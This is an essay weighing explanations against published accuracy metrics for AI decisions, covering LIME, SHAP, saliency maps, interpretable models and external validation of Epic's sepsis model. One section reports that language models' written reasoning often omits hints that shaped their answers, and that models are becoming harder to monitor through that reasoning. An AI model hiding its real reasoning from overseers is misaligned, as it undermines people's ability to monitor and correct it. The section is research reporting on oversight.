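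A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia has become a standard example for both sides. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct as a prediction, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered them. Many researchers conclude that doctors need to be able to see inside such models. London argues that the model was sound as a predictor of deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a purpose nobody had tested it for. That seems right, but a hospital that knew only the model's error rate would have had no particular reason to suspect the problem, because the model would have passed a test on the same hospitals' records.

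### Why explanations might not help users

Even if tests can mislead, explanations may be no better for judging when to rely on a system. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post hoc explanations give doctors only "ersatz understanding", because the explanations don't necessarily reflect how the model works. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation, which would make a careful doctor doubt both explanations.

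In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) show why this happens with LIME, one of the two common methods of feature attribution. A bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant called Steve. LIME builds a linear model that would also have refused him, and reports the weights the linear model gives to his income and debts. For another applicant, Stacey, the weights would be different, because the boundary between approval and refusal is a curve, which a straight line can touch at one point but can't follow everywhere.

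SHAP, the other method, adapts a rule from game theory for splitting a bill. Suppose a taxi costs $10 if Alice orders it alone, $15 if Bob does, and $20 if they share it. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she orders first and $5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob's is $12.50. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's features in roughly the same way. The shares are reasonable and add up to the total, but Alice could not learn from them how the taxi company sets its prices.

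Durán and Jongsma add that the explaining algorithm is itself opaque to the person reading its output. Someone looking at a heat map over a skin lesion has to trust that the classifier used the highlighted areas. Developers can test an explanation method, for example by checking how often its predictions match the model's. But a user who trusts the method because it passed such a test is relying on a quality metric, so anyone who defends explanations this way accepts much of the argument for tested reliability.

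Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also advise against requiring explanations for AI used in clinics, and recommend thorough validation instead. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can help auditors find a system's flaws and biases, but doctors may become overconfident when advice merely seems transparent. An auditor has time to compare many explanations and look for a pattern, as the researchers who found the X-ray fault presumably did, while a doctor with one patient has only one explanation to go on.

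These criticisms apply to post hoc explanations, not to interpretable models, as Babic, Gerke and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer interpretable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate, where a system decides who gets a scarce resource such as a dialysis machine, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance. They object to a general requirement to use interpretable models because it would mean giving up deep learning for tasks such as reading medical images, where they expect simple models to do worse.

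That objection is weaker for a fraud detector. Claims consist largely of structured data such as incomes, dates and hours, and Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept that complex models often have little advantage on such data. Rudin would therefore tell the agency to look for a model its staff can read before buying one they can't. Buijsman also cites several studies that found no clear conflict between accuracy and explainability, so the agency can hardly assume it has to choose between them.

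### Finding discrimination without opening the model

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) treats interpretability as a means to other ends, such as finding discrimination, and asks whether those ends require it. As Buijsman summarises the argument, anyone with access to the distribution of a system's outcomes can identify bias without knowing how the system works, and developers can correct it with methods that don't require an explainable model.

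In the fraud case, suppose 1,980 of the 9,900 honest claimants were born abroad and 7,920 were not. If the detector flags 297 of the first group and 198 of the second, its overall specificity is 95%, but it wrongly flags 15% of honest claimants born abroad and only 2.5% of the others. No claimant could discover this from the reasons for her own flag, unless those reasons included her country of birth or something closely related to it.

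Dutch tax authorities used a machine-learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Figures broken down by group could have exposed the disparity early, if someone had calculated them and had the power to act on them.

Explanations can also reveal unfairness that comparisons of groups miss. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) gives the example of a college that turns down an applicant partly because of her gender or her taste in music. If the explanation mentions either, she knows that the college treated her unfairly, even if she is the only person it happened to. A comparison of groups needs many cases and a record of who belongs to which group. It would probably never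 reveal a rule against fans of one band, because nobody would think to count them.

Krishnan also considers how a person should combine her own judgement with a system's output when the two conflict, and suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough. Buijsman doubts this because, in experiments, showing people which features mattered most did little or nothing to improve their use of a system. If he is right, the same doubt applies to many of the explanations providers now offer, since a list of important features is one of the most common kinds.

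### Checking and comparing figures

Defenders of metrics also point out that outsiders can check them. Anyone with suitable test cases and access to the system can recalculate its error rate, and a buyer can compare two products' results. Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy*, propose a public registry that would group AI systems by intended use and report the same measures for every system in a group. They expect developers to compete on the published figures, much as car makers compete on safety.

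Comparable figures could help affected people as well as buyers. In US employment law, an applicant who alleges discrimination must first show that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. If the employer answers that the practice serves a business need, the applicant must then point to another practice that would meet the need with less harm. Grabowicz and colleagues say applicants can rarely do this because they know so little about the alternatives. With a registry of such figures, they could name a rival product that is equally accurate and disadvantages fewer people, which they could not do with only a reason for their own rejection.

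A comparison is fair only if the tests are alike. Grabowicz and colleagues note that some developers of self-driving cars claim their cars go farther between crashes than human drivers do. But humans drive in all conditions, while the systems drive in near-perfect conditions or switch off just before a crash. A useful measure would have to specify conditions typical of human driving.

Developers also adapt their systems to any benchmark they can see, which raises the score without much improvement on new cases. Grabowicz and colleagues propose keeping testers and developers apart and testing systems on data the developers have never seen. This makes outside checking more credible but more expensive, since someone has to keep collecting fresh cases. Grabowicz and colleagues would also include explainability measures in the registry, so even these advocates of standard figures don't treat error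 rates as sufficient.

### From an accurate system to an accurate decision

Buijsman's main argument, aimed at people who care only about results, is that the most accurate system may not lead to the most correct decisions. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the decision using the system's output, so the outcome depends on how that person uses it. Buijsman cites experiments in which people overruled a system far more accurate than themselves, and others in which people with a better system paid less attention and did worse.

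In the fraud case, if officials treat every flag as proof, the agency refuses 495 honest claims and pays 5 fraudulent ones, so 500 of its 10,000 decisions are wrong. If officials instead examine all 590 flagged claims and correctly judge four in five of both the honest and the fraudulent ones, they refuse 99 honest claims and pay 19 fraudulent ones. With the 5 that the detector missed, 123 decisions are wrong. The detector is 95% accurate in both scenarios, but the agency makes about four times as many mistakes when officials treat every flag as proof.

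A defender of metrics can accept all this and ask for a better metric. Babic, Gerke and colleagues want regulators to find out how medical systems perform when their intended users operate them, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market through a procedure that only requires a maker to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a trial. A trial of the agency's detector would measure how often officials' final decisions were right, so it would count errors caused by ignoring the detector or trusting it too much. With that figure, a defender of metrics could answer Buijsman's point about reliance, but the AI Act requires only the accuracy of the system itself.

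Buijsman admits that there is limited evidence that explanations would improve those decisions. In most of the experiments he cites, common kinds of explanation made little difference. He thinks this is because they did not help participants understand the system. Participants who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do next, which is a reasonable test of understanding. His interpretation also has some support from a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did help. But this means his argument supports better explanations than most providers can supply today, and a legislator who requires explanations now will mostly get the existing kind.

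Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. A claimant can dispute the facts if she knows which data the agency used. But she may also object to the reasoning, since two people can agree about every fact in a file and disagree about whether those facts indicate fraud. To challenge the reasoning, she has to know how the agency got from the facts to its conclusion, and performance figures don't include that information.

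Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose letting affected people suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and have it tested against the system's own. Buijsman finds the idea valuable but hard to apply to an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly where the model's line is. A claimant might show that another system would have paid her, but she would still have to show why the other system's answer was right, and for that she needs to know what the first system got wrong.

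Developers also need reasons to stop a mistake from happening again. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. People could easily guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman concedes that the hope of precise repairs is partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it on different data. He sees some promise in research on finding and directly changing the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, though the side effects are hard to predict.

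He also makes the larger concession that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, people who care only about results have no grounds to reject it. The case for explanations would then have to rest on something other than results.

### What decision-makers owe the people affected

Several philosophers argue that people have a claim to reasons whether or not reasons make decisions more accurate. Similarly, under the law on fair procedure, a court should hear defendants even when it would reach the right verdict without them. Buijsman brings together three versions of the argument.

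Kate Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation* (2022), bases the claim to an explanation on informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules that govern them to pursue their goals under those rules, and to hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. Bram Vaassen, in *AI, opacity, and personal autonomy* (2022), argues that people who don't know how important decisions are made lose part of their ability to shape their own lives. Cardiff University's article gives the example of a school pupil who wants to go to college and can prepare if she knows that colleges look at maths grades and community service.

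In *Legitimacy, authority, and democratic duties of explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that organisations that use AI to make decisions gain power over the people they decide about, and that in a democracy the holders of power must be able to show that they exercise it properly. On this view, a benefits agency with a perfect detector would still owe the public an explanation, because citizens who cannot question how it uses its power have lost some control over their government.

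These arguments support different laws. To support self-advocacy after a refusal, a law must require the agency to give reasons to the person it refused. To help people plan, it must require the agency to publish its criteria beforehand. Lazar's argument concerns all citizens, including those who have never made a claim. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to individuals and only after a decision, so it serves the first purpose fairly well but the other two hardly at all.

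All three arguments face the familiar objections about trade secrets and cheating, which Cardiff University's article accepts as valid concerns to weigh case by case. For a fraud detector, the risk of cheating is mainly a reason not to publish thresholds in advance. An agency could still tell a claimant which discrepancy it found in her file, just as the police can tell a suspect the evidence against him without publishing how they choose whom to investigate.

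Some people also object that nobody can explain the output of a complex model. Cardiff University's article replies that organisations should then not use such models for high-stakes decisions. London would call this a double standard, since doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements and patients accept this. Buijsman answers that a doctor's stated reasons are useful even when incomplete, because a colleague can examine them and disagree. An error rate does not give the colleague any reasons to examine for the individual decision.

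### Reasons for the decision instead of the machine

Scott Robbins's *A misdirected principle with a catch* (2019) removes part of the conflict. As Babic, Cohen and Savulescu report his argument, an explanation should concern the decision, not the doctor or algorithm that made it. A patient who asks why she needs an operation wants to hear about her tumour rather than the workings of her surgeon's brain or a neural network.

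Babic, Cohen and Savulescu develop this by distinguishing motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. An appeals judge in the United States checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. They think people should assess algorithms in the same way, and conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct is more useful for contesting decisions and planning than understanding how the algorithm works.

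Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that transparency is not enough. They imagine a simple, open rule for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They are right that patients who understood this rule would trust it less, but those patients could object to the part about sports cars only because they could see it. If the same rule were hidden inside an opaque model, a hospital could give each patient it turned down a respectable medical justification, and none of them would learn that the rule penalized drivers of red sports cars.

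The benefits agency could go wrong in this way. Suppose its detector flags foreign-born claimants, and officials then search their files for discrepancies. Every refusal might rest on a real discrepancy and so be justifiable, while claimants born in the country with just as many discrepancies would be paid without a check. The reasons for each decision would not reveal this unfairness, but the rates at which the detector flags each group would.

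### Publishing goals, figures and safeguards

In a middle position, a model's inner workings may remain hidden, but organisations should publish much more than an error rate. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, in *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), and Buijsman, in *Transparency for AI systems* (2024), argue that organisations should publish what a system is for, how its designers turned that goal into a technical objective, and how well the system achieves it. Buijsman would include performance metrics, biases, and evidence on how well human oversight and appeals work.

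For the fraud detector, such a publication might state that the agency wants to recover as much money as possible, that the designers therefore gave more weight to large claims, and that 84% of flags turn out to be wrong. It might add how many claimants appealed last year and how many won. Citizens could use this to argue that the agency has the wrong goal or should stop using the detector. If they had only an error rate, they would not know the agency's goal, so they could not judge whether the designers had struck the right balance between missed frauds and false accusations.

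Buijsman acknowledges in a later article that this approach lets people speak up about the system as a whole but does little for someone who wants to challenge one decision, which can be wrong even if the system is acceptable overall.

A provider that explains its own model decides what to mention. Different explanation methods can highlight different features of the same model, and the provider can pick the one that makes the model look most reasonable. If the law counts this explanation as transparency, the provider can meet its duty while keeping the model, data and code secret. Journalists and researchers, who often expose faults that ordinary users miss, would then have nothing to check the explanation against. A mandate to explain could therefore leave the public with less openness than a right to see the documents themselves.

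Published metrics have a similar weakness when the provider chooses the test and reports the result, because a declared accuracy of 95% is then also the provider's own account of its product. Outsiders can verify the figure only with access to the system or the test data, and even then few buyers have the staff to do so. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities some of this access, but confidentiality rules limit what they may pass on. The argument that outsiders can check metrics therefore depends on rules about access and independent testing, as well as a duty to declare a number.

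### The honest claimant

Suppose one of the 495 honest people on the agency's list claimed for 60 hours of childcare, but a clerk misread her invoice and recorded only 40. If she learns that five in six flags are wrong, she has a strong argument against any rule that stops payments because of a flag alone, and a court or a newspaper could use the same argument. But she cannot use that figure to prove her honesty, since the 95 fraudsters could quote it too. If the agency tells her that she claimed more hours than it has on record, she can send in the invoice to show the mistake.

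An official who reads her file can find that discrepancy without knowing anything about the detector. Buijsman recommends arrangements that make use of this by keeping the system's output away from the final decision. In one example, which he takes from Zerilli and colleagues (2019), a health insurer uses an AI system to score incoming claims. The insurer automatically pays those with high scores and regularly checks some of them to make sure the system remains accurate. It sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the system's help, treating them as complicated cases. The employees approve a good share of these claims.

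If the benefits agency did the same, it would automatically pay the 9,410 unflagged claims without reading them, and only 5 of those are fraudulent. The measured error rate is enough to justify these payments, since claimants who are paid won't ask for reasons. Officials would read the other 590 claims and could give reasons for any refusal, so no claimant would lose money because of a number that nobody could explain.

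Buijsman's account omits some drawbacks of this arrangement. The 495 honest claimants wait longer for their money than everyone else, and the delay alone could harm a poor family. Officials may also guess that every file they receive has been flagged and become more willing to refuse claims. The agency could reduce this risk by mixing in some unflagged claims, but officials would then have more files to read.

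The arrangement also does not tell the claimant why the agency picked her out, because an official who has seen only her file can explain a refusal but not the flag. If she suspects that her birthplace influenced the flag, she needs either an accurate explanation of why the detector flagged her or figures showing how often it flags honest people from her group.

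## Technical tests of whether explanations are accurate

A claimant flagged by an agency's detector can rely on the explanation she is given only if it is true. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways of scoring explanations under the proposed AI Act and treats truthfulness as separate from explainability. A provider could therefore get a high explainability score for an explanation that misstates how its system works.

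Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the correct explanation of a complicated model's output to compare others with. Researchers instead test it indirectly, for example by damaging a model and seeing whether its explanations change, or by checking whether an explanation correctly predicts what the model does with a slightly different input.

### How the common methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain how a model classified a document, LIME deletes words at random to make thousands of altered copies and runs the model on each. It then fits its linear model to the results, giving the most weight to copies that are close to the original. The explanation is the short list of words with the largest weights in this simple model. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

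L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches the real model f near the case, π sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original, and Ω measures how complicated g is. A longer explanation can match the model better but is harder to read.

If the model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case being explained, no linear model will match it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling also adds some uncertainty, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations.

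SHAP divides an output among the features with the rule that split the taxi fare between Alice and Bob. The share of feature i, called its Shapley value, is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output from adding feature i to the features in S.

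Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.20 when it knows neither her income nor her debt, 0.35 when it knows only her income, 0.40 when it knows only her debt, and 0.70 when it knows both. With two features, each weight is ½:

Income: ½ (0.35 − 0.20) + ½ (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.225

Debt: ½ (0.40 − 0.20) + ½ (0.70 − 0.35) = 0.275

The shares add up to 0.50, the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among methods that add up feature effects, only this rule has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

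The proof behind SHAP settles how to divide a model's output among its features, but not how to compute that output when only some features are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills them in with values from other people's records and averages the results. Many versions also assume that features are independent, so they may combine a low income with a mortgage that no bank would grant on it. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so in practice SHAP usually estimates each feature's share from a sample of those sets.

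The shares can also be misread as predictions of how much the estimate would change if an input were withheld. Without information about the applicant's debt, the model's estimate would fall by 0.35, from 0.70 to 0.35, although the share for debt is only 0.275. Low income and high debt together raise the estimate by 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits that 0.15 equally between them.

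A counterfactual explanation is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered data and see whether the output changes. But many such explanations can be true of the same person. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied a common type of black-box model to a German credit dataset with 20 features and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

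### Explanations that barely change when the model breaks

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so accurate maps should change. Maps from plain gradients, which measure how much the output moves when each pixel changes slightly, did change, as did maps from GradCAM. But maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

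In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new models until they memorised the wrong answers. On new images, the models did no better than guessing. Guided BackProp still produced plausible maps for these models, marking most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If the same failure occurred in medicine, a map of a CT scan would look much the same whether the model had learned from real diagnoses or random ones.

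Saliency maps can look convincing because they pick out the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may assume that the model recognised the bird.

Later work made it less clear which methods pass the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomising the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed this version of the test. These results did not overturn the principle behind the test, and researchers still use it. *Disentangling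 Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier, whose built-in maps changed greatly after randomisation.

Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model, which is a weak requirement. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and a useless one of the same type on random labels. For the patient they show, even the SHAP explanations of the two models are hard to tell apart.

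### Different explanations of the same output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same output. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against it.

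Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. On COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where, for most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their most important regions, while two methods that score individual pixels had almost no correlation.

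These explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the methods measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves close to one case, while SHAP compares the case with other people's. But a refused applicant who receives one list of reasons won't know that another method would have produced a different list. Professionals don't have a good way to choose between methods either. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

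Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom matters most when the two sides have opposing interests. A company that makes a skin-cancer detector wants its explanations to help the doctors it works with. A bank that has refused a loan has less reason to be helpful, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the group of people with whom SHAP compares the applicant, and even the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a more complex one gave the same answer in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom the models agreed.

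Companies can also manipulate explanations. A bank, for example, can make its model look better than it is without stating anything false. An outside examiner who sees only the decision and the explanation can check whether the two are consistent, but not whether another explanation would have revealed more. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with access to the model would usually do better to test its decisions directly.

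Their argument shows that companies have the opportunity and motive to choose a favorable explanation, but not how often they do so. A law could reduce the opportunity by fixing the method, settings and comparison group in advance. The bank could then no longer pick the explanation that suits it, but the prescribed explanation might still be unfaithful, which also concerns credit regulators.

### Whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour

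An applicant who learns that her income counted against her will probably conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP cannot guarantee that this conclusion is correct. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if each feature gets the share it would get on its own when the features don't interact.

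They treat the use of an explanation as a test with its own sensitivity and specificity, like the hospital's screening tool. Someone looks at the share for income and decides whether the output would rise or fall if income rose. If the possible models include moderately complex ones, as neural networks easily do, then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, already reaches this limit. The proof works because SHAP also takes account of how the model treats people far from the applicant. By changing the model only for those people, the researchers can give the applicant's income any SHAP value without affecting how the model responds to small changes in her income. SHAP can therefore give her income the same value in two models that respond to a pay rise in opposite ways.

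The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested explanation methods on them. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, were close to guessing both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to a feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

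Some researchers have already drawn the kind of conclusion the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a team that studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's results.

Their alternative is to decide exactly what someone needs to know and then run the model many times. To find out whether a higher income would help the applicant, the bank can raise the figure in her file in small steps and record the output each time. This works for any model, but only for questions someone thought to ask, and only the bank or someone else with access to the model can do it. A law would require the bank to run such a test if it gave applicants a right to know whether a specific change would alter the decision, but not if it gave them only a right to "an explanation".

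### Faults that explanations exposed

Even so, explanations have revealed serious faults in models with good test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages came from the same collection, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

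The pneumonia case also shows the value of readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. They found the asthma pattern in a set of readable rules learned from the same records, and expected that the network had learned it too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what else the network had learned, so they recommended a simpler, less accurate model for use on patients.

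Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with a model that graphs each feature's effect on the risk and adds up the effects. The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk. They showed the same for heart disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Doctors could correct or remove a misleading graph before using the model. This is stronger than what a post hoc explanation could have provided, because the graphs are the model's actual calculation.

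*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The models were almost perfect on images from the same sources as their training data but much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The researchers also trained networks to alter X-rays so that positive images looked negative and vice versa, and these networks changed the text markers too. The explanations helped to identify the cause of a failure that the test on outside images had revealed.

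The same kinds of method can fail technical tests and still produce these successes, because a developer can treat an unreliable explanation as a clue and confirm it by experiment. These are also only the published cases, and nobody knows how many faults explanations missed.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

An interpretable model avoids most of these problems but may be less accurate. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) expresses the common view that interpretable models usually lose some accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She criticises a widely known diagram from DARPA, the US military research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The diagram's axes have no units, and its curve is not based on data.

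Rudin's main evidence comes from structured data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text repair notes. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains when it could understand a model's results, find errors in the data and try again. Its most accurate final models were simple. A comparison on one fixed dataset would miss this advantage because it gives researchers no chance to learn from the first model and improve the data.

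Simple models can also reduce user error. If staff mistype 1% of COMPAS entries, and each mistake is independent of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. The three-rule model of re-arrest has far fewer entries to mistype.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains on images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She has not encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but her experience is mainly in areas such as criminal justice, health records and energy. The pneumonia case suggests that the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model also depends on the tools available. Researchers in the 1990s gave up a good deal of accuracy for a model they could understand, while the model Caruana and colleagues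 used in 2015 did about as well as much more complex ones.

The benefits agency therefore can't settle the question from general studies. It can train an interpretable model and a complex one on the same past claims and compare their errors, a small expense compared with the harm of 495 false accusations. Its supplier may have no reason to offer this comparison because, as Rudin points out, a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a rule that customers could copy onto a card.

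A simpler model can also make post hoc explanations more dependable. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

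### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reads like an explanation, but it can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

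Both models are now old, and the test is limited because a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to mention the hint. On a hard problem, a model may have to write down intermediate steps to reach the answer, which makes the text more informative. This is part of the case for reading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the method misses some cases and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

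That warning now looks justified. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

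Models can now solve much harder problems without visible reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model in the tests had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes. When a model can solve a problem without written steps, any steps it does write may not be the ones it used.

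Monitoring models through their written reasoning will probably become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when the base model, which developers train first to predict text, makes better predictions. It also reports that later training can make models better at controlling what appears in their reasoning. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but they also expect this monitoring to become harder.

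An employer whose hiring tool runs on a language model can't assume that the tool's written reasoning explains why an applicant ranked 51st. The employer can change one detail of the application, such as the name or a gap in employment, and run the tool several times with each version. If the applicant's rank consistently changes, that detail affects it, even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

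## Technical tests of whether published metrics hold in use

An error rate measures how a system performed in a particular test. A hospital that relies on a provider's published rate assumes that its own patients, definitions and working practices resemble those in the test, and that nobody selected the rate as the best of several results. Either assumption can be wrong even if the provider calculated the rate correctly.

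### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical records software, released a model in 2018 that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already acted on many of the cases it did find, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

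The gap came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. Epic could therefore have published the higher AUC and still complied with a law requiring a truthful one.

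Differences between hospitals matter too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. A single team assessed all nine, so differences in patients and working habits probably explain more of that range than differences in definition. Some of Epic's other figures held up well, but a buyer could not have told from them which to trust. Its model for predicting that a patient will deteriorate reached 0.79 in outside tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own, while its end-of-life model reached 0.76 against 0.89.

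The usual remedies are external validation, in which outsiders test a model on data from elsewhere, and local testing by each hospital. External validation exposed the problem with the sepsis model, but the model stayed in use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original version.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one in all four systems. These results are encouraging for local tuning but don't isolate its effect, because Epic had also redesigned the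 model and all four systems had tuned it.

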